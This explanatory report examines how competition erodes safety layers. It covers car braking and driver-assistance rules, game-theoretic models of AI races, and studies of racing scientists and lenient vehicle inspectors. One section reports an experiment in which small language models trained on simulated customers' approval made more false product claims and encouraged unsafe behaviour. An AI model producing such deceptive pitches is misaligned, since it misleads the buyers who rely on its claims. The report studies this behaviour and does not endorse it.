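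The promise was also modest. A system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 mph in a test at 25 mph, and it did not have to detect pedestrians. When every company has to agree to a joint promise, it tends to be limited to what the least willing company will accept. Still, an imperfect system on nearly every car may prevent more crashes than an excellent one sold as an option.

In 2024, NHTSA adopted a much stricter rule that requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. As issued, the rule gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. The main carmakers' trade group, which had supported the pledge, sued to overturn the rule in January 2025. It argued that the 62 mph requirement was not practicable with available technology and could make cars brake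 unexpectedly.

The objection to the braking rule can't be about losing to a rival that leaves out automatic braking, because the rule covers everyone who sells cars in the country. The rule would remove the competitive reason for weak automatic braking, but not the expense of better systems or the fear of phantom braking.

China tightened its rules after a crash on 29 March 2025 that killed three university students. A Xiaomi SU7 with driver assistance switched on was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province when it approached a closed lane. By Xiaomi's account, the car warned the driver of an obstacle, and the driver took over at most a few seconds before the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h. The car was the standard version, which had no lidar. Lidar might have detected the barrier sooner at night, but Xiaomi's timeline alone is not enough to establish that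 it would have.

The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, and to stop using software updates to test unfinished features on their customers. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory safety standard for driver assistance that would require track tests, road tests and monitoring of the driver's attention. The ministry planned to apply the standard from 2027.

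These measures address the driver's role as a safety layer more than the sensors. If one company advertises its car as self-driving, a rival that honestly describes the same system as a driver aid will lose sales, and buyers of the first car will pay less attention to the road. Banning such advertising removes that advantage for every company at once. The draft did not require lidar. Xiaomi had already made it standard, though no rule required it, on its next model, the YU7, which went on sale three months after the crash. By then, Xiaomi's customers had a strong reason to ask what the cheaper SU7 lacked.

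## Mathematical models of safety in a technology race

Competition can lead a company to remove a safety layer it values. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a carmaker $8 million in lost sales but prevent $30 million of expected harm. A third of that harm, $10 million, would fall on the carmaker through lawsuits and lost customers, and the rest on other people. Without rivals, the carmaker runs the test because it comes out $2 million ahead. Now suppose a rival could launch during that month, which adds a 10% chance of losing a $50 million market, an expected loss of $5 million. Testing now costs the carmaker $13 million and saves it $10 million, so it skips the test. If the rival makes the same calculation and also skips the test, neither company gains a lead, and both products are more dangerous than either company wanted.

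Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when this reasoning holds. In most models, racing can make companies less careful than they would like to be. The models differ on whether better information, safer technology and greater danger ease or worsen the problem.

### A race that the less careful team can win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has three main ingredients:

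- Capability (*c*) is how good a team is at building the technology. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Safety (*s*) is how careful a team chooses to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity (*e*) is how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's technology causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

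In one example, two teams race with µ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. If one team then cut its safety by 0.01, it would win one more race in 100. Each extra win is worth 1, so its expected payoff would rise by 0.01. The cut would also add a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team would be better off on balance, so it has an incentive to cut safety, and so does the other team.

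As both teams keep cutting safety, winning becomes less valuable because it more often ends in disaster. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain from another small cut has fallen to 0.005, which equals the loss from the added risk, so they stop. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, as it did before the cuts, but its expected payoff has halved from 0.5 to 0.25.

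With *n* teams, the formula for this case is *s* = µ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1. A larger µ makes the race safer because skill then decides more races and cutting corners decides fewer. Less enmity also helps. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
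| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. A team with four rivals would win only one race in five, so it loses little by taking extra risk, while a small cut in safety improves its chances as much as it would with fewer rivals. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins in a crowded field. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

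More surprisingly, information about capabilities can make teams less careful. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.8 and the runner-up's is 0.6, with enmity at 1. The runner-up would score 0.6 if it took no precautions, so the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2 and still be sure of winning. It wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. Against a runner-up at 0.1, the leader could have kept a safety level of 0.7. But when two teams draw their capabilities at random, the average gap between them is only a third of the range, so the leader's safety level also averages a third. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are more careful because they can't tell whether a given cut in safety would change the result. A team that knows only that it is weak can still tell that it has little hope of winning without cutting corners.

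This finding depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), a small lead raises the chance of victory without guaranteeing it. Teams then compete less intensely if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. On balance, publishing everyone's capabilities is safer than letting each team know only its own, unless small leads are close to decisive.

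### When a rule helps and when it wastes benefit

In Armstrong's model, teams calculate their equilibrium strategies, but real companies may copy whichever competitor seems to be doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this imitation with a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy those that earn more. Some developers always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start safely and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

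Each race takes a number of rounds, with a small benefit in every round and a large prize at the end. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and move faster, but they may lose all their winnings in a disaster, and others may discover that they are skipping precautions. If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the benefits earned during the rounds.

Suppose unsafe developers in a short race move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. The table gives the prize per round of the race, ignoring the small benefits and costs along the way. The prize is worth 100 per round when safe developers finish the race. An unsafe winner finishes sooner, so its prize is worth 150 per round before accounting for disasters.

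| Chance of disaster if unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | One unsafe, one safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 and 0 |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 and 0 |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 and 0 |

At 60%, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but each earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does. A rule that forces both to be safe raises each developer's earnings from 30 to 50. At 20%, the same rule lowers each developer's earnings from 60 to 50, which is what Han and colleagues mean by regulation that wastes benefit. At 90%, safe behaviour spreads without a rule.

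Safety is better for the group when the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/*v*, where *v* is the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when the chance is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). For a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and regulation helps when the chance of disaster is between them. That range widens with more than two competitors, because a larger group is more likely to contain a developer who neglects safety and wins.

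In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the distant prize, and developers lose those earnings whenever they are caught being unsafe. Safe behaviour therefore usually spreads by itself. It can spread even when the risk is so low that developers would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that case.

That advice depends heavily on the model's measure of welfare, which is the average payoff of the developers. In the 20% row, one unsafe developer in five suffers a disaster and the group still comes out ahead, since a disaster only destroys winnings. An extension spreads the damage among the competitors but still leaves out harm to bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a test car. Counting that harm would lower the threshold at which regulation starts to help, perhaps to a very small chance of disaster. The model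 is better suited to products whose failure mainly hurts their makers.

### How racers spend safety gains on speed

Making a technology safer can also make people use it more recklessly, an effect called risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) analyses this effect in a race between two states for a military technology. In each period a state can wait and learn more, deploy a cautious version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

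In one of the draft's examples, enmity is low, one state is ahead, and a cautious version carries a 5% risk for a state with the leader's knowledge. According to the draft, behaviour changes when the risk of the most powerful version crosses roughly 17%, and again at roughly 20%. Solving the model with the same numbers gives the totals below.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the two states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
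|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and deploy a cautious version only if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a cautious version and the laggard waits, but both deploy their most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 17% |
| 10% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 11% |

An invention that cut the risk of the powerful version from 25% to 16% would therefore make a disaster about four times as likely. At 25%, both states held back because of the danger, but at 16% they no longer would. Further improvements would then reduce the overall risk, but even if the powerful version's risk fell to 10%, a disaster would still be nearly three times as likely as at the start.

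Safer technology reliably lowers the total risk when the competitors would deploy their most dangerous version anyway. They are more likely to do so when enmity is high, so safety research is most useful in races with the most enmity. Less enmity never raises the risk of disaster in this model.

Uber's test cars may be an example of risk compensation. Bruce Landsberg of the NTSB thought managers dropped the second operator because the cars were performing so well. If he was right, Uber gave up some of the safety it had gained from better software to do more driving with the same staff.

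Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong about close races. If a state is behind but badly wants to win, and its crude technology might just work, it has reason to deploy the technology before understanding it. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and it becomes more careful. A race with such a laggard can therefore be more dangerous than a tie. If the laggard is too far behind to have a chance, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and the race is safer than a tie.

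### When customers, courts and regulators make safety pay

Drug companies also profit from launching first, but they don't generally compete by skipping safety trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accept that racing could make AI companies less careful. They think the most plausible explanation for the difference is that older industries bear more of the cost of their own failures, through customers, liability law and regulation.

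Customers, courts and regulators can each change a different assumption in the race models. In Armstrong's model, the prize is worth the same however careless the winner was, but customers who recognise a dangerous product will pay less for it or refuse to buy it. The model also makes a disaster equally bad for everyone, whereas a court can make the company that caused it pay more than its rivals. Finally, each team in the model can choose any level of safety, but a regulator can set a minimum.

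The two-team example, with its 50% chance of disaster, shows how much difference each change could make:

| Change to the model | Chance of disaster | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay in proportion to the winner's safety | 0% | They can't tell how safe the product is |
| The team that causes a disaster pays a penalty worth half the prize | 17% | The harm is more than the company can pay, or nobody can trace it to one company |
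| A regulator requires a safety level of at least 0.9 | 10% | The regulator can't measure safety, or companies move abroad |

The percentages depend on the sizes chosen for each change, so they aren't evidence that customers work better than courts. None of the three changes has to end the race. Under the regulator's minimum, each team still wins half the time, and its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.45, so a company could sensibly lobby for a rule that it would not follow alone. The carmakers' 2016 promise on automatic braking worked similarly, though without a penalty.

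Askell and colleagues expect all three incentives to be weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers can't inspect a complex model for hidden faults, and its makers may not understand it well enough to warn them. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Because a company can lose only what it owns, it has little financial reason to worry about disasters larger than one that would bankrupt it. Customers can also create pressure against safety, as they did with the 737 MAX, which was cheaper for airlines to adopt if pilots needed no simulator training.

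The race may also be less winner-takes-all than the models assume. Late entrants can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite researchers who argue that late entrants often do better than pioneers. If losing is only half as bad for a team, the chance of disaster in the two-team example falls from 50% to zero. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may wait too long to deploy, because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiment. Premature deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more similar.

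### Whether great danger slows a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that companies will not slow down to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin them all, however large the risk. A company loses just as much if a rival causes the catastrophe, so the loss cancels out when the company compares deploying with holding back. It then deploys as if the risk did not exist.

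*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. The result is similarly bleak for crowded markets. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a firm that drops out still suffers any catastrophe its rivals cause, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

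The conclusion changes if firms can watch each other and adjust as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research.

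What they do depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two possible gains from racing. Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 when it advances at full speed and shrinks at a rate of 1 when its rival does, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the firm in front slows down alone, it gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1. When the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, these two numbers are the thresholds:

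| Rate of disaster when ahead of safety research | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The firms race, because even a joint slowdown isn't worth it |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing and pacing can both last, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing can last, but a race at full speed can't, because the leader would gain by slowing down |

In this model, the risk of catastrophe affects the leading firm's decision because the firm can reduce that risk by slowing down. If it expected the catastrophe to happen regardless, the risk would give it no reason to hold back. But if development is already far ahead of safety research, waiting for safety to catch up may take so long that the leader prefers to keep racing, even in the range where pacing could otherwise last.

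Fudenberg and Koh also reverse Armstrong's conclusion about information. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only affect that choice. When firms can respond to each other, a firm that sees a rival speed up can punish it by racing too, and that threat helps keep both slow. A firm that can hide its progress until release can build a lead before anyone reacts. In the middle range of risk, a long enough delay in seeing a rival's progress makes pacing impossible.

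Quick detection does not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which each firm can make one irreversible decision to stop. When the firms only moderately trust each other to be rational, faster news of a rival's decision can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

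Faster safety research favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model because it lets careful firms advance faster, so they give up less by being careful. The finding on risk compensation differs because Stafford and colleagues make the reckless option less dangerous, which leads more states to choose it. By this reasoning, a better automatic test that cuts a month of checking to a week should reduce the pressure to skip testing, while a feature that makes untested products a little less dangerous may increase it.

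*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting the share of computing power each developer spends on more capable AI would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one developer follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost.

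Safety spending without a limit on speed also helps less than the common rule. Requiring every developer to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the model's starting level, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%. Developers can still race, so the last and most dangerous stage passes too quickly for safety research to keep up.

Gan separates two reasons for racing. Developers compete for commercial leadership, and each ignores the harm it could cause others. In a version with a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing only the competition for leadership closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Gan's figures imply that making each developer count all the harm, while leaving the competition in place, would close about 81%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because each reason strengthens the other. The second result suggests that liability law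 could help in principle, but no court could collect damages for a catastrophe that destroyed every company in the industry.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that developers would choose to race that fast. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether competition is actually that strong. It also holds each developer's spending on safety research fixed during the race, so it covers speed but does not address companies removing safeguards.

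### Predictions that could be checked

Outsiders could observe evidence on several of the points where the models disagree. Armstrong's model predicts less safety when the top two competitors are known to be close, while Stafford's predicts that a laggard with a real chance may be more reckless than two equals. Researchers could compare how much testing companies do when they are behind, level and ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tries this with people in a laboratory game and reports that falling behind led to unsafe development. Uber fits the pattern of a frustrated laggard, but its case is weak evidence because it is only one company and had other reasons to cut corners.

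Risk compensation should also be observable, because companies would respond to better safeguards by releasing products sooner or removing other layers of protection. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that, at moderate levels of risk, a company will slow down if it sees its rival slow down, and speed up soon after its rival does. Records of release dates and testing times could reveal this pattern, although companies may also move together because they all received the same new chips or faced the same new law. It is easier to count competitors than to measure their enmity or their private estimates of the risk of disaster, so studies of market structure are the more practical test of these models.

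Some of the models' assumptions have little evidence behind them, the simplest being that the race has a single winner. Waymo and Tesla both sell robotaxi rides in Austin, and a company that launches second there can still make money. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Companies in such a race would still have a reason to hurry, but the reputations they earned along the way would continue to affect them.

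The assumption that a catastrophe harms every competitor fits an AI that escapes human control better than it fits a car crash. Uber's fatal crash halted its own testing but not Waymo's. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold even when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and Han and colleagues assume from the start that a setback harms only the competitor that has it. The assumption of shared harm matters much more in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms hold back because a disaster would end both businesses. A company that expected an accident to ruin only its rival would have less reason to slow down when its rival did.

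Most of the models also treat safety as a single quantity that a company can raise or lower, with effects that everyone understands. Real companies choose among safety layers that overlap in ways they may not have measured. Uber, for instance, dropped its second operator without knowing how much protection it was giving up. Such a company may cut far more safety than it intended, even under mild competitive pressure.

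## Experiments and statistics on competition and corner-cutting

Most of the race models predict that competition makes companies less careful. Testing this requires comparing people or firms that face more competition with similar ones that face less. Experimenters can assign the level of competition at random. Researchers who study real firms have to find places where competition differs for reasons unrelated to safety, and then rule out other explanations.

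Most of this research measures honesty or the quality of work, which are only partial stand-ins for safety. The results are mixed, and the reasons they differ help show where competition is likely to weaken safety layers.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

Economists have argued since Adam Smith about whether competition makes people behave better or worse. In one well-known experiment, people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they competed in a market, but later experiments with other designs were inconclusive. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked 45 research teams to each design an experiment on the question. Huber, Dreber and colleagues then recruited 18,123 people online and randomly assigned about 400 to each design. Every design compared people who competed with a control group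 who did not.

The designs otherwise had little in common. One team asked people to solve puzzles and report their own scores, paying 10p for each correct answer. People in the competing group could also win 70p by reporting a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent. The team then measured how much everyone exaggerated. Another team had people move sliders on a screen and, in the competing group, gave £10 to the best of 25. It then asked everyone how much of 50p they would give to charity.

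On average, competition worsened moral behaviour by 0.086 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.14. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the control group would behave better than a random person from the competing group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

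The average effect is small partly because competition worsened behaviour in some designs and improved it in others. Seven designs produced reasonably clear evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two produced reasonably clear evidence that it made behaviour better, and 36 produced no clear result. Chance alone would cause some disagreement among groups of 400, but Huber and colleagues calculated that the true effects also differed, with a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten, however many people took part.

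One possible explanation is that competition does harm only when bad behaviour helps people win. Exaggerating a puzzle score could win the 70p, but being mean to a charity could not win the £10, because that contest was already over. Huber and colleagues found that this feature, whether winning paid money, and the kind of behaviour measured together explained only about 6% of the variation between designs. The comparison was weak because it included only 45 designs, so the explanation could still be right. Nobody has yet shown which details of an experiment determine the result.

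Some of the average effect may also come from flaws in the designs. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear evidence of harm. In four designs, noticeably different numbers of people dropped out of the competing and control groups, which can bias a comparison. Without those four, the average effect falls to 0.066.

This is good evidence against the idea that competing generally corrupts people's character, but it is weaker evidence about companies. In 19 of the 45 designs the moral choice could not affect who won, whereas a company that cuts a month of testing does so because that month might decide whether it beats its competitors. The participants were also playing for small sums against strangers they would never meet again, while an engineer at Uber faced managers, deadlines and the possible closure of the division. The main lesson for later research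 is that a single experiment on competition, even a well-run one, can easily give a misleading result.

### Language models trained to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight AI models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

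El and Zou had a model write two pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between them. They then trained the model on the pitch the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They tested the trained model against the untrained one on 1,024 new products and used GPT-4o to look for claims that the product description contradicted or did not support.

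Selection of this kind can increase deception even if nobody wants it. Suppose 2% of a model's pitches contain a false claim, and a pitch with a false claim beats an honest one 60% of the time. About 2.4% of the winning pitches will contain a false claim, so a model that learns to copy the winners will make false claims a fifth more often. In one of El and Zou's examples, the untrained model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning the material. After training, it wrote that the case was soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description.

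The table gives the results of the second version of the training. A model that had not improved would win 50% of its contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
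| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. The exception was Llama on social media, which attracted more engagement while making fewer false claims, so success did not always depend on deception. El and Zou also found that populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased in both models.

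The most quoted percentages make the effect look larger and tidier than it was. The paper's summary reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different versions of the training, and deception rose by 5.7% in the version that produced the sales gain. After training, Qwen made about four more misleading sales pitches per 1,024, and its sales barely rose.

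El and Zou checked one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. So the simulation seems to predict first impressions fairly well. But the simulated customers never receive the product, so the simulation can't show how buyers react to it. A real customer who buys a "silicone" case and receives a plastic one may return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, and a seller who expected that would have a reason to train its model differently.

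The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of competition between companies. Each contest was between two pitches from the same model, and the training rewarded whatever the audience preferred. A company with no rivals could train a model the same way to sell more phone cases, and would presumably get the same false claims. El and Zou have shown that training a model on customers' approval can weaken one safeguard, the model's truthfulness. Competition matters if it makes companies more willing to train models this way or less willing to check the results, but the experiment tested neither.

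### Games about an AI race

In simulation games, people play the roles of the companies and governments that would have to make these decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe one such game, Intelligence Rising, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

These games can show how informed people reason when a rival is about to overtake them, including which agreements they think of and why they break them. They are poor evidence of how likely a race is to end badly, because the designers decide how dangerous the technology is and what players can do about it. The charity that now runs Intelligence Rising exists partly to raise awareness of AI's risks, so its games give those risks a large role. The laboratory race game in which falling behind led to unsafe development is better suited to measuring an effect, though its players had much less to think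 about.

### Scientists racing to publish

Biologists who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins often race other teams to publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these races to study how competition affects careful work. Their data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit finished structures. The archive is unusually well suited to the question because every structure comes with objective measures of quality, such as the finest detail the data can distinguish.

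Some proteins matter more than others, for example because they might lead to a drug. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what a scientist could have known before starting, and called this its potential. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and these structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

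Important proteins might also be harder to work with, so competition is not the only possible reason. Adjusting for each protein's size and complexity made little difference to Hill and Stein's results. They also compared university and company scientists with publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job was to add a wide variety of structures to the archive. These groups had much less reason to race. Only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's.

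On the least important proteins, both groups of scientists did work of about the same quality. As the proteins became more important, quality fell much faster among the scientists who were racing. Comparing the declines in the two groups separates the effect of competition from any extra difficulty that important proteins pose for everyone. By this method, competition led scientists to finish high-potential structures, which typically took about 1.8 years, more than four months sooner and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

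That estimate may be too low. The structural genomics groups also did somewhat worse on important proteins, perhaps because they cared a little about being first. If so, subtracting their decline removes some of the effect of competition. Difficulty alone does not easily explain why these groups spent longer on important proteins while the racing scientists spent less time on them.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared. Scientists who thought they had strong competition said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks. The survey measured stated intentions, so it's weaker evidence about behaviour than the archive. But random assignment rules out the explanation that competitive projects are simply harder. Making fewer quality checks is also the closest thing in this research to a company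 shortening its safety tests.

Competition to be first makes scientists rush even though the losers keep most of the credit. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to get into a top journal. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, making the loss half as bad can remove the danger completely.

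Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again. The main cost was therefore the duplicated work, which Hill and Stein put at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Repeating the work is a reasonable remedy for a low-quality protein structure but not for a fatal crash. Software falls between the two, because a company can repair a fault after release but can't undo the harm the fault has already caused.

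### Inspection stations that pass too many cars

Vehicle inspection is a safety layer that governments often pay private garages to provide. The garage is supposed to fail a car that pollutes too much, but its customer wants a pass. In New York State, owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and most garages also hoped to sell those owners repairs. Garages could not compete on price, because the state fixed it at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere.

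Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. On average, 93% of cars passed. They found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after accounting for the neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage.

That is a small effect, roughly one more pass for every 80 cars that would have failed. It is also only a correlation. Stations cluster in busy districts, where mechanics might be better at repairs or owners might look after their cars. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for cases where nearby stations should make no difference if competition was the cause:

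- **Stations with no customers to lose.** Some 442 stations tested only the vehicles of organisations such as police departments and universities. Their pass rates did not rise when they had more neighbours.
- **Cars that are harder to cheat for.** A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer memory, which also resets several internal checks. Inspectors could pass a car built between 1996 and 2000 with two of these checks incomplete, but a newer car with only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.
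- **Owners who don't shop around.** Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations when they had alternatives, and competition did not measurably raise their pass rate.

Better mechanics or more careful owners would not produce all of these patterns. For instance, they are unlikely to explain why the benefits of a busy district stopped at cars built in 2001, the year the rule changed. The study never observed anyone cheating, but its evidence that competition was the cause is strong.

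Each extra rival raised new stations' pass rate by about 0.29 points, four times the effect on established stations. Most of the new stations that closed did so within two years, so they badly needed customers and had little reputation to protect. This fits Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a competitor who is behind but still has a chance may take the greatest risks.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, and explains why New York's was so small. Chile's government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each town. Between 2015 and 2024 it let new competitors into 13 markets, mostly because the number of cars had grown. The study followed older cars through repeated inspections at the same station, before and after the new company arrived, and compared them with cars in towns where no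 new company had arrived.

A new rival raised the pass rate at existing stations by about 10 percentage points. For the pollution test alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations failed about half as many cars as before. The change began about six months before the rival opened. The existing stations knew by then that it was coming, and Barahona and colleagues suggest that these stations wanted a reputation for easy passes. Inspections also became 26% shorter, which could mean better service or less careful checking. These changes happened even though regulators made unannounced visits every week.

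Going from one company to two had a large effect, and each further company added little. New York's stations already had many competitors, so one more could not change much. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, Chile's crowded capital, and found no clear effect either. A study of an industry that is already competitive can therefore miss most of competition's effect.

The Chilean figures are less certain than the New York ones in some respects. They are based on 13 towns, and they become smaller and noisier if the calculation doesn't allow for a separate gradual trend at each station. But the government chose when competition increased, which makes the study closer to an experiment.

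The study also tested whether weaker inspections did any harm. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in towns with a new competitor, though with wide uncertainty, and the increase faded after two years. Accidents did not measurably increase, even though stations had become as lenient in checking brakes and steering as in checking exhaust fumes. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers notice bad brakes themselves, and repair them or drive more carefully. Competition therefore weakened one safety layer, but other layers may have compensated. Accidents also have many causes, so a small increase could have gone undetected.

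Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared cars' actual emissions with the competition they faced, measured by the maker's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose. It found more cheating where competition was fiercer. The study has no equivalent of New York's police garages or Chile's new entrants, so it's weaker evidence that competition causes cheating, but it concerns large manufacturers' product design decisions.

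### Where competition did not make things worse

Competition often improves quality, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge, because customers leave firms that serve them badly. For example, in 2006 the government gave patients in England more choice of hospital while still fixing the price that hospitals received for each treatment. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared hospitals with several nearby competitors to hospitals with few, before and after the change. Patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die, and their treatment cost no more.

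That study and the Chilean one use similar methods but reach opposite conclusions, which suggests that the difference lies in the markets. Prices were fixed or capped in both, so hospitals and garages could attract customers only by offering something else they valued. Competition improved patients' survival because patients want to survive and their doctors can help them choose a hospital with good results. Car owners want a certificate, and other people breathe most of the fumes, so competing garages passed more cars.

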